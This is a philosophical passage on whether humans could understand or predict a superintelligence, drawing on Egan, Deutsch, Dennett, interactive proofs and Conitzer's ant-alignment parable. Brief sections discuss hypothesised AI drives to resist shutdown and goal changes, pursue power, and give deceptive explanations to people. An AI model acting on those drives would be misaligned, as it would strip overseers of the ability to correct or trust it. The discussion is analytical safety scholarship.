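### Egan's very large notebook

The Australian science fiction writer Greg Egan gave a short, popular version of the argument in a 2008 interview with the philosopher Russell Blackford, who quoted it on his blog in *Interview with Greg Egan* (2009). They had been discussing how science since Copernicus has repeatedly shown humans to be less special than they thought. Egan thought there was a limit to this. He said humans have crossed a threshold that, in a certain sense, puts them on an equal footing with any other being that has mastered abstract reasoning.

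He compared two of his own computers, an Amiga 500 from 1988 and an iMac from 2008. Apart from responding to outside events in real time, the Amiga could do anything the iMac could, if he had the patience to swap floppy disks all day. He suspected that "something broadly similar" was true of minds. Aliens with a billion-year head start would know a great deal that we didn't, but he believed we could understand whatever they had to say, given enough patience and "a very large notebook".

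Egan offers this as a suspicion and supports it with an analogy rather than a theorem. He doesn't say whether we would use the notebook to emulate the aliens' brains or, as students do, to take notes and go back over the hard parts. He probably meant the second, since he imagines the aliens telling us things, but the theory of computation guarantees only that the first would work. How far a student can get with notes depends on the student and on whether anybody can teach the subject in pieces she can manage.

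His exception for outside events matters more for minds than for an old Amiga. People who want to understand a superintelligence may need to know what it is about to do, but a person emulating it by hand would find out long after it had acted.

### Deutsch's universal explainers

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), Deutsch makes the stronger claim that a mind which can create explanatory knowledge at all can in principle explain anything that can be explained. Explanatory knowledge consists of accounts of how things work and why, as opposed to rules of thumb. Deutsch defines people as entities that can create it, which they do by guessing at explanations and criticising the guesses. *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism* quotes his conclusion that "there can be only one type of person: universal explainers".

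His book describes many systems that became universal through a small change somebody made for a more limited purpose. The Romans had no symbol for anything above a thousand, so they wrote larger numbers with rows of Ms, which is tallying in thousands. With ten digits and the rule that a digit's value depends on its place, a child can write any whole number. Deutsch notes that the genetic code stopped changing when it described only single-celled creatures, and the same code now describes human brains.

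If minds became universal in the same way, our ancestors may have needed to be only slightly cleverer than other apes to cross the threshold. That would fit the LessWrong commenter's remark that people were barely smart enough to build a civilisation. But the examples show only that such jumps occur, not that human thought made one. We can't check this the way we can check whether a system of numerals covers all the whole numbers, because we have no list of everything there is to understand.

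Deutsch also argues that nothing could be beyond our understanding. The astronomer Martin Rees had suggested that some aspects of reality might be beyond our brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch replied that if Rees meant our brains lack speed or memory, we could build computers to provide more. If he meant something else, he was claiming that the world is not explicable, which Deutsch thought amounted to believing in the supernatural.

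The second half of this reply needs more argument, because something that a particular mind cannot grasp may still have a good explanation. Dogs cannot understand salaries, for example, but salaries are not supernatural. Deutsch himself agrees that the world is stranger than apes can conceive. He exempts humans because he thinks that they alone on Earth create explanations, so his reply to Rees assumes that a mind able to create some explanations can reach all of them.

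Elsewhere in the book he gives an argument that does not rely on that assumption. If some physical change were impossible to bring about with technology, however much anyone knew, that would be a regularity in nature. Regularities have explanations, so this one would be a law of nature or follow from one. He concludes that anything the laws of nature do not forbid is achievable, "given the right knowledge". Even if this is right, acquiring that knowledge might take a mind quite unlike ours.

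A review of the book on Fourmilab overlooks this gap. The reviewer writes that humans can in principle explain everything, either by persisting or by building the necessary tools, and he counts "perhaps our own intellectually transcendent descendents" among those tools. By that standard, the first fish could do calculus, because their human descendants can.

Explanatory universality would let us do much more than computational universality would. Deutsch points out that the computer in a washing machine could do astrophysics if someone gave it the right program, enough memory and suitable connections, but it couldn't write the program itself. A universal computer can run any program it is given, whereas a universal explainer has to come up with new ideas by itself. Turing proved that universal computers are possible, but no comparable theorem shows that universal explainers exist or that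 humans are among them.

### The clerk in the Chinese room

The pseudonymous essayist gwern replied briefly to Egan online, complaining that he had equivocated over the word "we". If a person spent millions or billions of years emulating a superintelligence step by step, gwern argued, the understanding would belong not to the person but to the whole system of person, rules and notebook, which gwern called the Chinese room.

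The name comes from a thought experiment that the philosopher John Searle published in 1980. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook written in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. He looks up the characters by their shapes, follows the instructions and passes back other characters. His answers are so good that the people outside think they are corresponding with a native speaker, but he has no idea what they have asked him.

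Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding. Many of his critics replied that the room as a whole understands Chinese, even if the man doesn't. The two sides still disagree about computers, but both accept that the man doesn't understand Chinese. Gwern's objection depends only on that point, because Egan's claim was about what humans could come to grips with, and the man is the human in the room.

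The definition of an effective method strengthens the objection, because such a method must require no insight from the person following it. Turing could be sure that a clerk can carry out any computation by hand only because she does not need to understand it.

In the same discussion, one reader said he had always found Egan's remark funny, because no amount of thinking time would have given him the ideas in Egan's novels. Someone correctly replied that he could produce such ideas by emulating Egan's brain neuron by neuron, even if the notebook had to be the size of the Milky Way.

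A better reply from Egan's defenders is that a clerk can do more than follow the rules. She can stop the emulation, change one number and run it again. If the mind she is emulating speaks English, she can ask it what it is thinking about and why. Understanding can also come later, as it does for the many children who learn long division as a meaningless routine and then work out why it works. By one of the standards in the first section, the clerk already has some understanding, because she can find out how changing one part of the system affects the rest. But a mechanic can usually predict what a change would do to an engine, while the clerk has to run the computation again and still may not see why the result changed.

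So emulation gives a person an excellent opportunity to study another mind, but it doesn't guarantee that she will learn anything. The chess player who checked every line to mate was in a similar position, although she already knew the basic concepts of chess, and a person emulating another mind may not know the concepts it uses.

A person can also understand a machine without being able to emulate it. Nobody can do what the accelerating machine does, but most readers can follow an explanation of its method in a few sentences. If carrying out a computation is neither enough for understanding it nor always necessary, then we cannot establish what humans can understand just by showing which computations they can carry out.

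### Thirty-two thousand years for part of a word

The cost of emulating even an existing machine by hand is enormous. A language model generates text one word-piece at a time, and each piece requires a great deal of arithmetic. Suppose that a model needs 10<sup>12</sup> operations per piece, and that a person does one a second without sleeping. There are about 31.6 million seconds in a year, so the first piece would take her

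10<sup>12</sup> ÷ (3.16 × 10<sup>7</sup>) ≈ 32,000 years.

She would have had to start during the last ice age to finish today. If she fitted fifty operations on each sheet of paper, her stack of paper would be about 2,000 kilometres high. An answer of 500 pieces, roughly a page of text, would take 16 million years.

Now suppose all eight billion people alive share the work perfectly. Each does 125 operations, so humanity finishes the piece in 125 seconds and the page in about 17 hours. This assumption is generous to Egan's side, since many operations need the results of earlier ones and people would actually spend most of their time passing notes.

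The usual reply to objections about the resources required is that the definition of a comprehensibility threshold sets resource limits aside. That is correct, but one reader of the *Interview with Greg Egan* remarked that being able to understand the physicist Edward Witten given arbitrary amounts of time didn't help him much, because his time was quite limited.

Time isn't the only obstacle to understanding, because sharing the calculation cuts the time from 32,000 years to two minutes without helping anyone understand more. A lone clerk halfway through knows that a certain product came to 0.37 but has no idea what the text is about. In the shared version, each person does two minutes of arithmetic, and nobody learns anything about the text except the person who reads it at the end. She could have learned as much by reading the model's own output.

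None of the eight billion clerks understands any part of the computation beyond arithmetic such as seven times eight, whereas the physicists who found the Higgs boson each understood some part of their work. This difference counts against saying that humanity as a whole understood the computation, although Dennett would at least not rule that out on the ground that understanding has to be in individual heads.

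### Universality in a row of cells

Some systems that plainly understand nothing are also universal. One example is Rule 110, a *cellular automaton* made up of a row of black or white cells that all update at once at every tick of a clock. A white cell turns black if its right-hand neighbour is black, a black cell turns white if both its neighbours are black, and every other cell stays as it is. In 2004 Matthew Cook published a proof that Rule 110 is universal. With the right starting pattern, a long enough row could carry out any computation that a supercomputer can.

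If universality were enough to understand everything, Rule 110 would have passed the comprehensibility threshold. One reader of Egan's interview made the same point with earthworms, which have neurons and sensors, as we do, but will never understand us.

The computer scientist Stephen Wolfram, who has studied simple programs like Rule 110 for decades, goes much further in *Alien Intelligence and the Concept of Technology*. He proposes a *Principle of Computational Equivalence*, which says that almost any system whose behaviour isn't obviously simple, such as a planet's swirling atmosphere, performs computations as sophisticated as any others, including those in a human brain. He offers this as a generalisation from experiments with programs, and few would call it proven. But if he is right, storms are on an equal footing with us, as Egan's aliens are.

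Universality alone doesn't mean that we understand storms, or that they understand us. Wolfram treats the weather as an "alien intelligence" that people can relate to only after scientists find a way to translate its workings into human terms, as astronomers did when they described the motions of the planets mathematically. He thinks such translation is possible in principle between any two of these systems, because both are universal, but he asks how far an observer can go while "maintaining their coherence and integrity". If someone had to become a different sort of mind to understand a storm, it would be doubtful whether a human had understood it.

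Defenders of human universality can reply that the program is what matters. Rule 110 does nothing of interest unless somebody supplies the right starting pattern, while a person can read instructions, follow them, notice that they are bad and write better ones. Another reader of the interview compared two chess programs that run on the same hardware, Chessmaster and Rybka. He put Rybka about 400 rating points ahead, which would mean that it scores roughly ten times as many points in games between them.

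This is a good reply, but accepting it means giving up the original argument. If the program makes the difference between a person and a row of cells, it could also make the difference between a superintelligence and a person. It follows from the theory of computation that a human with a notebook could run the superintelligence's program, but not that the program already running in human heads can understand it.

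### From carrying out a thought to understanding it

The argument shows that if an advanced mind computes in the ordinary way, a person could perform each of its steps, however long and strange its thoughts may be. With enough paper, people could also check that it had followed its own rules correctly. So anyone who thinks such a mind would be incomprehensible to us has to say that the difficulty is in how the steps fit together.

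Adding up the whole numbers from one to a million shows what understanding requires beyond the ability to carry out a computation. A clerk who does one addition a second would finish in eleven and a half days, with the right answer but no idea why the numbers add up to it. Someone else notices that 1 and 1,000,000 make 1,000,001, as do 2 and 999,999, and so on for all 500,000 pairs. She multiplies to get 500,000,500,000 in under a minute, and could explain the method to a friend. This second person understands the result because she has found a description of the work that is much shorter than the work itself.

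The argument for a unique threshold therefore needs the further premise that someone could explain whatever another mind can understand in steps small enough for a human to grasp, and that a human could combine those steps to understand the whole. Deutsch's claim that people are universal explainers is roughly this premise. It is a claim about human minds and the things they try to understand, and no theorem about Turing machines implies it.

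There is some evidence for the premise. People have repeatedly found short explanations for things that once looked too complicated to understand, such as the motions of the planets. They also combine ideas, so someone who has learned what a mortgage is can use the concept as a single item in later thoughts. However, some computations may have no shortcut. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ, but they needed a computer to check nearly two thousand cases, and nobody has since found a proof that a person could comfortably check by hand.

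Harald Striepe, who also commented on the *Interview with Greg Egan*, thought that conscious understanding requires holding enough of a subject in mind at once to see how its parts are related. A notebook can store any number of parts, but a person still has to bring them together in her head, a few at a time. Bundling helps because it turns many parts into one. If people can do this without limit, Egan may be right about his aliens. But if some ideas are lost when divided into pieces small enough for a person to hold in mind, she could copy every line of an alien's reasoning into the notebook, check it all, and still not understand it.

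## Knowing what an advanced mind is doing without knowing how or why

Someone who copied out an alien's reasoning line by line without ever understanding it might still know that the alien was trying to build a bridge. This suggests that we could partly understand a more advanced mind. We might often correctly say what it wanted, and even name its method, without knowing how the method worked or why it wanted the result. This is a stronger claim than Finney's, since his insects predict people without being able to describe them at all.

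### Treating something as an agent

In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) described three ways a person playing chess against a computer could try to predict its next move. From the *physical stance*, she would trace the currents through its circuits, which would work in principle but take far too long. From the *design stance*, she would ignore the circuits and follow the program, assuming that every part does its job, as people do when they expect an alarm clock to ring. But the best chess programs of 1971 were already so complicated that even their designers could not predict them this way. Her best hope was the *intentional stance*, which meant asking what a sensible player would do if it wanted to win and knew where the pieces were.

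Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, describes a way to predict what something will do without knowing anything about what is inside it. The observer decides to treat it as a rational agent. She works out what it ought to believe, given what it has been able to notice, and what it ought to want. Then she predicts that it will do whatever serves those wants if those beliefs are true. This works on people and mice, and to a limited extent on thermostats.

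Such predictions are coarse. A chess player often has about thirty legal moves, of which perhaps half a dozen are worth considering, so the stance narrows the choice but doesn't determine the move. We also can't use it to predict exactly which shares a trader will buy, though we might be sure that he won't buy utilities today.

Coarse predictions can capture something that exact ones miss. Dennett imagines Martians so good at physics that they can predict every movement on Wall Street, particle by particle, without thinking of anybody as wanting anything. One of them competes with a human at prediction. They listen as Mrs Gardner answers the telephone, learns that her husband will be home within the hour with his boss, and asks him to pick up some wine. The human predicts that a car will stop outside and two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian predicts the same,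 but only after calculating details such as how the car will brake to avoid a collision five miles away. He can't see how the human did it, or that the bottle would still have arrived if the husband had taken a different road or gone to a different shop.

In this story, only the weaker mind knows what is going on. Dennett thinks that such patterns of belief and desire really exist wherever there are intelligent beings. If so, a superintelligence with aims would have its own pattern, whatever its circuits were like, but we might not be able to recognize it. The human who overheard the call could predict the wine because he already knew about bosses and dinner guests. Mrs Gardner's dog would also have been right to treat her as an agent, but it would not have predicted the wine.

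The observer also needs a way to tell what the agent wants. For creatures on a distant planet, Dennett suggests finding out what threatens and sustains them, and assuming that natural selection has made them want to survive and reproduce. That would not help much with a mind that somebody had built, or that had redesigned itself. Observers who may credit an agent with any desires they like can also explain anything it does. For example, a lectern behaves exactly as if it believed it stood at the centre of the civilised world and wanted to stay there. Dennett rejects this description because we already knew the lectern would stay put and chose its desires to fit. People who watched a superintelligence for a year could make the same mistake. They might come up with goals that explained everything it had done so far, but that would mean little until they had used those goals to correctly predict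 something new.

### Predicting that the master wins

The intentional stance is less useful for predicting the computer's moves when it plays better than its opponent, because she can no longer work out its best move. She can still predict that she will lose.

Yudkowsky's essay *Belief in Intelligence*, on the site Read the Sequences, examines this sort of prediction. He supposes that the world champion Garry Kasparov is playing a lesser grandmaster, Mr. G. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell their styles apart, so in any given position he would guess the same move for either of them, the best one he could find. Yet he expects Kasparov to win. He compares this to a friend driving him to the airport in an unfamiliar city. He can't predict each turn, but he is confident that they will reach the airport.

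Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* names this state of mind after Vinge. As an agent becomes more capable, we become less sure of what it will do and more sure of how things will turn out. Exact prediction is impossible because anyone who could always predict the moves of Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat Kasparov in 1997, could play just as well by making those moves.

Uncertainty about a strong chess player's moves differs from uncertainty about dice. Suppose you write down the odds of each move Deep Blue might make, and a second player, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random using those odds. On any single turn, you give each move the same probability for both players. Now suppose each makes a move you thought very unlikely, because you estimated that it gave the player only a 40% chance of winning when another move offered 80%. RandomBlue has probably picked a bad move, and you can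 expect to beat it sooner. But Deep Blue chose the move because it rated it above every alternative, including the one you preferred. Your 40% estimate was most likely wrong, and you should expect to do worse than you had thought.

This reasoning requires knowing the goal. We know Kasparov's goal from the rules of chess. For the drive, Yudkowsky says he must know that his friend wants him to catch the flight, plans well enough to get him there, and knows the city. If the friend secretly wanted him to miss the flight, the friend's knowledge of the city would make Yudkowsky more likely to miss it.

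Arbital suggests inferring an agent's goal from the results of its past actions. If those results have a short description, we can guess that the agent was aiming for them and expect more of the same. But which descriptions are short depends on the observer's concepts. An observer with no concept of checkmate might find no short description of Kasparov's wins, or might find a wrong one, like the dog's theory that its owner goes out hunting.

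We may also know an advanced mind's goal and have no idea how it will achieve it. *Strong uncontainability* gives the example of someone from the tenth century who is asked how people a thousand years later might cool a house. She might suggest building it somewhere colder or leading a stream through the living room, but she would not think of an air conditioner. Even with the complete blueprint, she wouldn't expect the machine to work until somebody told her how pressure affects temperature and how electricity drives a motor. Still, if she knew that the builders were competent and wanted a cool house, she could safely predict that the house would be cool. She could also learn the physics, which a chimpanzee could not, and it is an open question whether we would be more like her or the chimpanzee in relation to a more advanced mind.

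### What almost any agent would want

We may be able to predict some of an agent's aims without knowing its final goal. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain tendencies unless somebody explicitly counteracted them. They would try to improve themselves, protect themselves from harm, acquire resources and use them efficiently, and nearly all of them would stop others from altering their goals. Bostrom generalized the idea in 2012 as *instrumental convergence*, in a definition quoted by Tarsney (2025) in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* Some things would improve an agent's chances of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. For example, a machine can't fetch coffee or achieve most other goals if it has been shut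 down.

Tarsney represents complete ignorance of an agent's goals by treating every outcome as equally likely to be its favourite. He also assumes that the agent always chooses whatever has the best expected result by its own ranking. Suppose one door leads to outcome A and another lets the agent choose between B and C. Its favourite is behind the second door in two cases out of three, so an observer should bet two to one that it goes there. The bet would be a good one even if A, B and C belonged to a level of reality for which she has no concepts.

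If we put a fourth outcome, D, behind the first door, the odds become even and she can predict nothing. Tarsney proves more generally that neither power nor any other convergent aim can rank all the options an agent might face. So in many situations we can't tell which option an agent will take without knowing something substantial about its goals. He thinks predictions from instrumental convergence are more useful for agents that have a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. That seems right, because an agent that could bring about any outcome could bring about its favourite, whatever that was.

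Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, makes the main objection, that an agent might not pursue something even if it would be useful. He writes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Nor does wanting some money imply wanting unlimited amounts at any cost. Thorstad is criticising the argument that AI systems will take power from humanity, but his point applies to any weaker mind that hopes to use instrumental convergence to predict a stronger one without knowing what else it cares about. The weaker mind needs that knowledge to predict whether the stronger one will act on a convergent aim, and how far it will go.

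Tarsney considered an earlier paper by Thorstad and still concluded that there is "at least an element of truth" in the claim that power is a convergent aim. The two views are compatible, because we might be right that an advanced mind had a use for our land and still not know whether it would take it.

A weaker mind may also fail to recognise what counts as a resource. An ant might correctly infer that people need resources, but it might expect them to fight over sugar and dead beetles, and it would not notice a copper mine. Humans are better placed, because physics gives us good reason to think that any machine needs energy and matter. Even a rough understanding can be enough to identify a threat. The Xerces blue, a butterfly that died out as San Francisco grew over its habitat, could have foreseen the danger if it had understood only that large animals take up space.

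### A test by someone who cannot solve the problem

Mathematicians can state precisely what a weaker mind can learn from a stronger one that it neither understands nor trusts. In an *interactive proof*, a prover with unlimited computing power tries to convince a verifier with modest computing power that a claim is true. The verifier can ask questions and toss coins. Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson described a clear example in the 1980s.

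A *graph* here is a set of dots with lines joining some of them. Two graphs are the same if we can turn one into the other by moving the dots around without adding or removing a line. Six dots joined in a ring differ from six dots joined as two separate triangles, although both graphs have six lines, with two meeting at every dot. Anyone can see this difference, but nobody could if there were thousands of dots. We can show that two graphs are the same by saying which dot corresponds to which. Showing that they differ seems to require ruling out every possible matching, and graphs with just sixty dots have about 8 × 10<sup>81</sup> of them. Some methods are much faster than trying every matching, but nobody has found one that is sure to be quick for every pair of graphs.

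Suppose that a prover claims that two graphs differ. The verifier can test the claim like this:

1. She secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the graphs.
2. She shuffles its dots at random, keeping the lines attached.
3. She shows the prover the shuffled graph and asks which of the two it came from.

If the graphs really do differ, the shuffled graph matches only one of them, and a powerful enough prover will always give the right answer. If they are the same, a shuffled copy of the first looks exactly like a shuffled copy of the second. The prover can then only guess, however intelligent it is. The chance that it guesses correctly for 20 rounds is

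(1/2)<sup>20</sup> = 1/1,048,576,

or about one in a million.

If the prover passes, the verifier can be nearly certain that the graphs differ, but she has not learned what the difference is or how the prover detected it. She already knew the right answer to every question she asked, since she had tossed the coin. She can't use a record of the session to convince a friend, because she could have written it herself.

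Similar tests work for much harder problems. In 1990, Adi Shamir proved that a prover can convince a verifier of the answer to any problem that a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, no matter how long it took. One such problem is working out who would win from a given position in the board game Hex, on a board of any size, if neither player made a mistake. So a novice could become almost certain that a master had a forced win without being shown how to play it.

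However, the verifier has to understand the claim. She knows what a graph is and what it means for two graphs to differ, but she could not test a claim about things she had no concept of. The prover also must not find out how the coin landed, which might be hard to guarantee if the prover is a superintelligence. The "why" that she lacks here is the reason a mathematical fact is true. She doesn't learn the prover's motives from the test either, such as why it was interested in graphs or willing to answer her questions. Asking the prover 20 times what it wanted would not help, because the test works only for questions she already knows the answer to.

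### Ants giving orders to people

A weaker mind may want to direct a stronger one as well as describe it. Researchers call getting AI systems to do what people want *alignment*. *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, by the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer, illustrates the difficulty with imaginary memoirs by humans whom ants have somehow aligned with the ants' interests. The humans are supposed to do what the ants want, as the ants understand it, which may not be what we would think best for ants.

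In the first memoir, the humans build bridges for their colonies and spear anteaters, with little regard for their own safety. Then the ants start dying in large numbers. The humans have no theory of infectious disease, because none of their tasks required one, and they aren't sure whether they should do anything about the deaths. They keep looking after the remaining ants as before, satisfied that they are doing their jobs well.

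The humans in the second memoir may act more independently, and they get deep satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they cover much of the land with anteater farms. They release the animals right beside ant colonies to spear them, and sometimes an anteater eats many ants first. Conitzer contrasts this with the familiar story about an AI that turns everything into paperclips. The AI's makers could have foreseen that result, but the ants could not have foreseen anteater farms, and nobody could explain the farms to them afterwards.

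In the fifth memoir, Conitzer tries the obvious remedy of forbidding any action that ants would not recognise. The humans now understand the fungus that is killing the ants, and they steer infected ants away from the nest, which ants can recognise. But they may not develop an antifungal drug, because that is too far beyond what an ant could understand, and many colonies collapse.

In the last memoir, the humans try to do what the ants would want if the ants understood as much as humans do. A Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences has concluded, after some controversy, that ants would like to travel near the speed of light so that they could watch other colonies develop faster. The narrator helps build their spaceships. Conitzer doubts there is any fact about what ants would want here, because an ant that could understand the choice would no longer be much like an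 ant.

The anteater farms are a serious problem for the middle position. An ant could have truthfully said of those humans, "They want to kill anteaters," and correctly predicted many spear attacks. But this description would not have warned the ant about what mattered most to it. People can pursue any goal by many means, and the ant's idea of killing anteaters covers only the means that ants know about. We might likewise describe a superintelligence's goal correctly and approve of it without knowing what pursuing it would involve.

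How much this should worry us depends on how far above us such a mind would be. Conitzer assumes that it would be roughly as far above us as we are above ants, and that nobody enhances human brains. He acknowledges that AI might instead go only a little beyond the most talented people, in which case we could still follow what mattered with a lot of effort and help. He doubts this, partly because people have made little progress towards an intuitive understanding of quantum physics in the century since it was first developed. But people can understand a theory without finding it intuitive.

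### Asking it to explain

The ants could not talk to the humans about the farms, but we could ask a superintelligence what it was planning. Some people expect it to be an excellent teacher, because the ability to communicate with lesser minds seems to increase with intelligence. Humans can get simple wishes across to dogs and chimpanzees, while a fish cannot explain anything to an amoeba. But humans can only teach dogs things dogs can think about, such as where to sit and which shoes to leave alone, and even a better trainer could not teach a dog about mortgages.

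Someone in an online discussion of this question proposed a test of whether an explanation had worked. The machine explains its aims, then describes several possible futures, and a person tries to rank them in the machine's order of preference. If she ranks them more accurately than she would have before the explanation, she has learned something about what the machine wants, whatever words they used. With five futures, a perfect score is unlikely to be luck, because there are 120 possible orders.

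This is a good test of whether somebody can predict a machine's preferences, but it would not have saved the ants. If they could have taken it, they would have ranked the future with the most speared anteaters first, and so would the humans who ran the farms. The descriptions of the futures could be accurate and still leave out the farms. With a shared language, the ants could have asked where all those anteaters were coming from. Being able to ask a machine such questions is a real advantage for us, but we would have to notice that there was something to ask about, or the machine would have to volunteer it.

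A superintelligence would also have to be honest. It could choose an explanation because people would accept it, and they might find that explanation clearer than the truth. They could compare what the superintelligence said with what it did, but only where they understood what it was doing.

### Words used on trust

Even if we couldn't understand its explanations, a superintelligence might give us a word for what it wanted. Most people who use the word "quark" know only that quarks are very small and have something to do with atoms, but they can still talk about quarks and correctly say that protons contain them. In the 1970s, the philosopher Hilary Putnam admitted that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech. He argued that his word "elm" still meant elms because he relied on other English speakers who could tell the difference, which we could call *reference by deference*.

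Suppose a superintelligence tells us that nearly everything it does is for the sake of *fleem*, and that no human can grasp what fleem is. We could then truly say, "It wants fleem." A baggage handler is in a similar position when he sees the airport code YZF on a suitcase. He can put it on the right plane even if he has never heard of Yellowknife, in northern Canada, but he can't tell from the code whether the owner will need a coat.

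So a word we use on trust may only point to a goal without describing it, but it can still be useful. We could ask the superintelligence whether a particular plan would produce more fleem. If a second machine also wanted fleem, we might suspect that the two would conflict. If we learned that producing fleem takes huge quantities of cold water, we could warn fishermen. As we learned more about what fleem requires and leads to, the word would increasingly describe the goal as well as point to it, even if we still didn't know why the superintelligence wanted fleem.

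People who take "quark" on trust rely on physicists, who check one another's work and whose subject other people could have learned too. Reference by deference doesn't require the experts to be human. But if fleem really were closed to us, no human could ever check what the machines said about it. We might be unable to tell whether the word referred to one thing or several, or whether the superintelligence had made it up to stop us asking.

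### Deferring to minds that know more

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks how we should regard minds that understand far more than we do. He imagines some ten million digital minds descended from human ones, each running on a fifty-storey building full of computers. They spend a thousand years trying to understand the world, including its physics, art and philosophy. He distinguishes two ways of deferring to them. In *concrete deference*, we assume that they have answered our own questions, such as which drugs work against cancer or which theory of consciousness is true. In *sublime deference*, we assume that they think in ways we can't, about topics we can't conceive of, and that they are less like teachers to us than like Einstein to a mouse.

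Carlsmith thinks we should defer in both the concrete and the sublime way. He warns against letting sublime deference replace concrete deference, because people already know a lot about the world and many of their concepts seem to work well.

Accepting the word "fleem" would be an instance of sublime deference. But Carlsmith's distinction also raises a doubt about goals we can express in familiar words. As people learn more, they often add new concepts and keep the old ones. Cave dwellers knew about rocks, and we know about both rocks and electrons. At other times people stop using the old concepts. Someone in 1500 might have expected us to have found the best exorcism techniques by now. Carlsmith expects a good deal of this second kind of change in philosophy, where he thinks we are still confused about subjects such as consciousness.

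If he is right, some of our statements about an advanced mind's aims are safer than others. "It is building a power station" would probably remain true, as statements about rocks have. "It is trying to reduce suffering" depends on ideas about consciousness that such a mind might have replaced. If it had, we would be like a visitor from 1500 who watched a doctor treat a patient for epilepsy and reported that he was casting out a demon. She would know that the doctor wanted the fits to stop, and could predict that he would come back if they didn't, but she would be wrong about what he was treating and might expect him to pray.

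## One threshold, several or none

The visitor from 1500 could have stayed, gone to medical school and learned what epilepsy is. Whether humans could catch up with a more advanced mind in the same way depends on how it differs from ours. If there is only one threshold and we have already passed it, the more advanced mind differs only in speed, memory and knowledge. But there may be further thresholds, each with subjects that minds below it can't understand, as dogs can't understand employment. There may also be no thresholds, because ability varies too gradually, or in too many ways, for any line to separate minds that can understand everything from those that can't.

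If there is only one threshold and we have crossed it, we should be able to overcome any failure to understand a superintelligence by spending more time or finding more helpers, and there should be a sharp break somewhere between honeybees and people. If more thresholds lie ahead, some failures would remain however long people worked on them, and we might find several breaks in the history of life. If there are no thresholds, we should understand a machine well on some subjects and badly on others, and do gradually worse as its problems got harder, with no point at which everybody suddenly failed.

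### General intelligence as all or nothing

In one version of the unique threshold, which comes from an online debate about AI, a mind either has general intelligence or lacks it. A mind that has it can model any situation, including an abstract one, and this ability requires universality. It can also plan with a new model without first learning by trial and error which actions work.

If somebody erased your memory of noughts and crosses, told you the rules again and gave you an hour to think, you would expect to beat a machine that moved at random easily, without first playing hundreds of games in your head. You could work out that the centre square lies on four of the eight winning lines, each corner on three and each remaining square on two, so the centre is probably a good place to start. An animal that finds a new fruit, by contrast, has to bite it to learn whether it is good. According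 to this proposal, a planning method either works with whatever the mind has just modelled or it doesn't.

Another participant answered that animals may plan in the same way with poorer materials. Nobody can give a crow this test, because nobody can explain noughts and crosses to it. People come to the game with ideas such as "turn" and "line" that others have taught them. Programmers also combined universal computers with very general planning methods decades ago, but the programs did not suddenly become good at everything. Most of the improvement since then has come from other changes.

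This reply leaves room for a threshold, but a much lower one, which crows and old computers may have passed. If so, passing it does little to make more advanced minds comprehensible, since crows still can't understand human concepts such as mortgages.

### People and honeybees

In a related argument, a forum author claims that the median human is closer to the best superintelligence possible with finite resources than to a honeybee. He accepts that nobody can grasp certain concepts unaided, but thinks this is because they are too big to hold in mind at once, a problem that pen and paper solve. He answers the objection that an ant's nervous system may be universal too by arguing that people can learn to carry out any program, and invented the idea, whereas nobody can teach it to an ant.

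One critic asked at what IQ a person becomes able to learn anything, and whether 70, 80 or 90 would be enough. Another said he knew people who would never understand decimal points, however long they studied. If the threshold is sharp, it could fall within the human range, with some people below it. If it is fuzzy, a superintelligence might be further past it than any human. Defenders of a threshold can reply that the people who struggle with decimals had poor teachers or gave up too soon, which may be true of many of them, though nobody has shown that it is true of all.

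Even if pen and paper do remove every limit on what we can grasp, a difference in reliability alone could leave us far behind. Someone who gets one step in twenty wrong will complete a hundred-step plan without a mistake only about 0.6% of the time, since

0.95<sup>100</sup> ≈ 0.006.

A mind that made one mistake in a hundred million steps would complete a plan of a million steps 99% of the time. A person who read that plan at one step a minute would need nearly two years without a break. She might understand every step, in which case the only barrier would be time.

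### Was there a threshold in our own past?

If our ancestors crossed a threshold, every healthy human mind should be able to do some things that no other animal's can. In *Darwin's mistake*, Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008) argue that such abilities exist and that Darwin was wrong to call the difference between human and animal minds one of degree. They accept that animals are good at learning relations they can perceive, but think that only humans reason about how one relation resembles another. Preschool children understand that a bird is to its nest as a dog is to its doghouse, even though a nest looks nothing like a doghouse. Penn and his colleagues also think that only humans explain events by causes nobody can see, such as forces and other minds' intentions. If so, the dogs that waited longer when a person withheld food on purpose were responding to her movements rather than her intentions.

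Researchers often test this ability with a matching task. If the animal sees two identical objects, AA, it has to choose BB over CD. If it sees two different objects, EF, it has to choose GH over JJ. Baboons and pigeons can pass versions of this test that use larger groups of objects. In another experiment, three orangutans and a gorilla passed with pairs, without having been taught any language or symbols. This looks like good evidence for continuity, because the right choice matches the sample only in how its objects relate to each other.

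Penn and colleagues object that an animal could pass by judging how varied each display looks and choosing one that looks about as varied. They point to an experiment with two adult baboons and two adult humans. The displays showed sixteen icons, either all alike or all different. Both species learned the task and could do it with new icons. When the experimenters reduced the sample from sixteen icons to two, the people's performance barely changed. The baboons still did well when the two icons were alike, but did no better than chance when they differed.

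Entropy, a measure of variety, explains why. A display of *n* different icons has an entropy of log<sub>2</sub> *n*, so sixteen different icons have an entropy of 4 and two have an entropy of 1. Identical icons have an entropy of 0, however many there are. For an animal that judges by variety, two different icons are therefore much harder to tell from identical ones than sixteen are. People mostly treat "same" and "different" as two separate categories, so one difference is enough for them to call a display "different".

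Two baboons are a small sample for a claim about all nonhuman minds. Variety also affects people's answers in such tests, and most people, but not all, draw a sharp line between no variety and any variety. Even *Darwin's mistake* describes the break as a difference in the degree to which minds can handle relations as a symbol system does.

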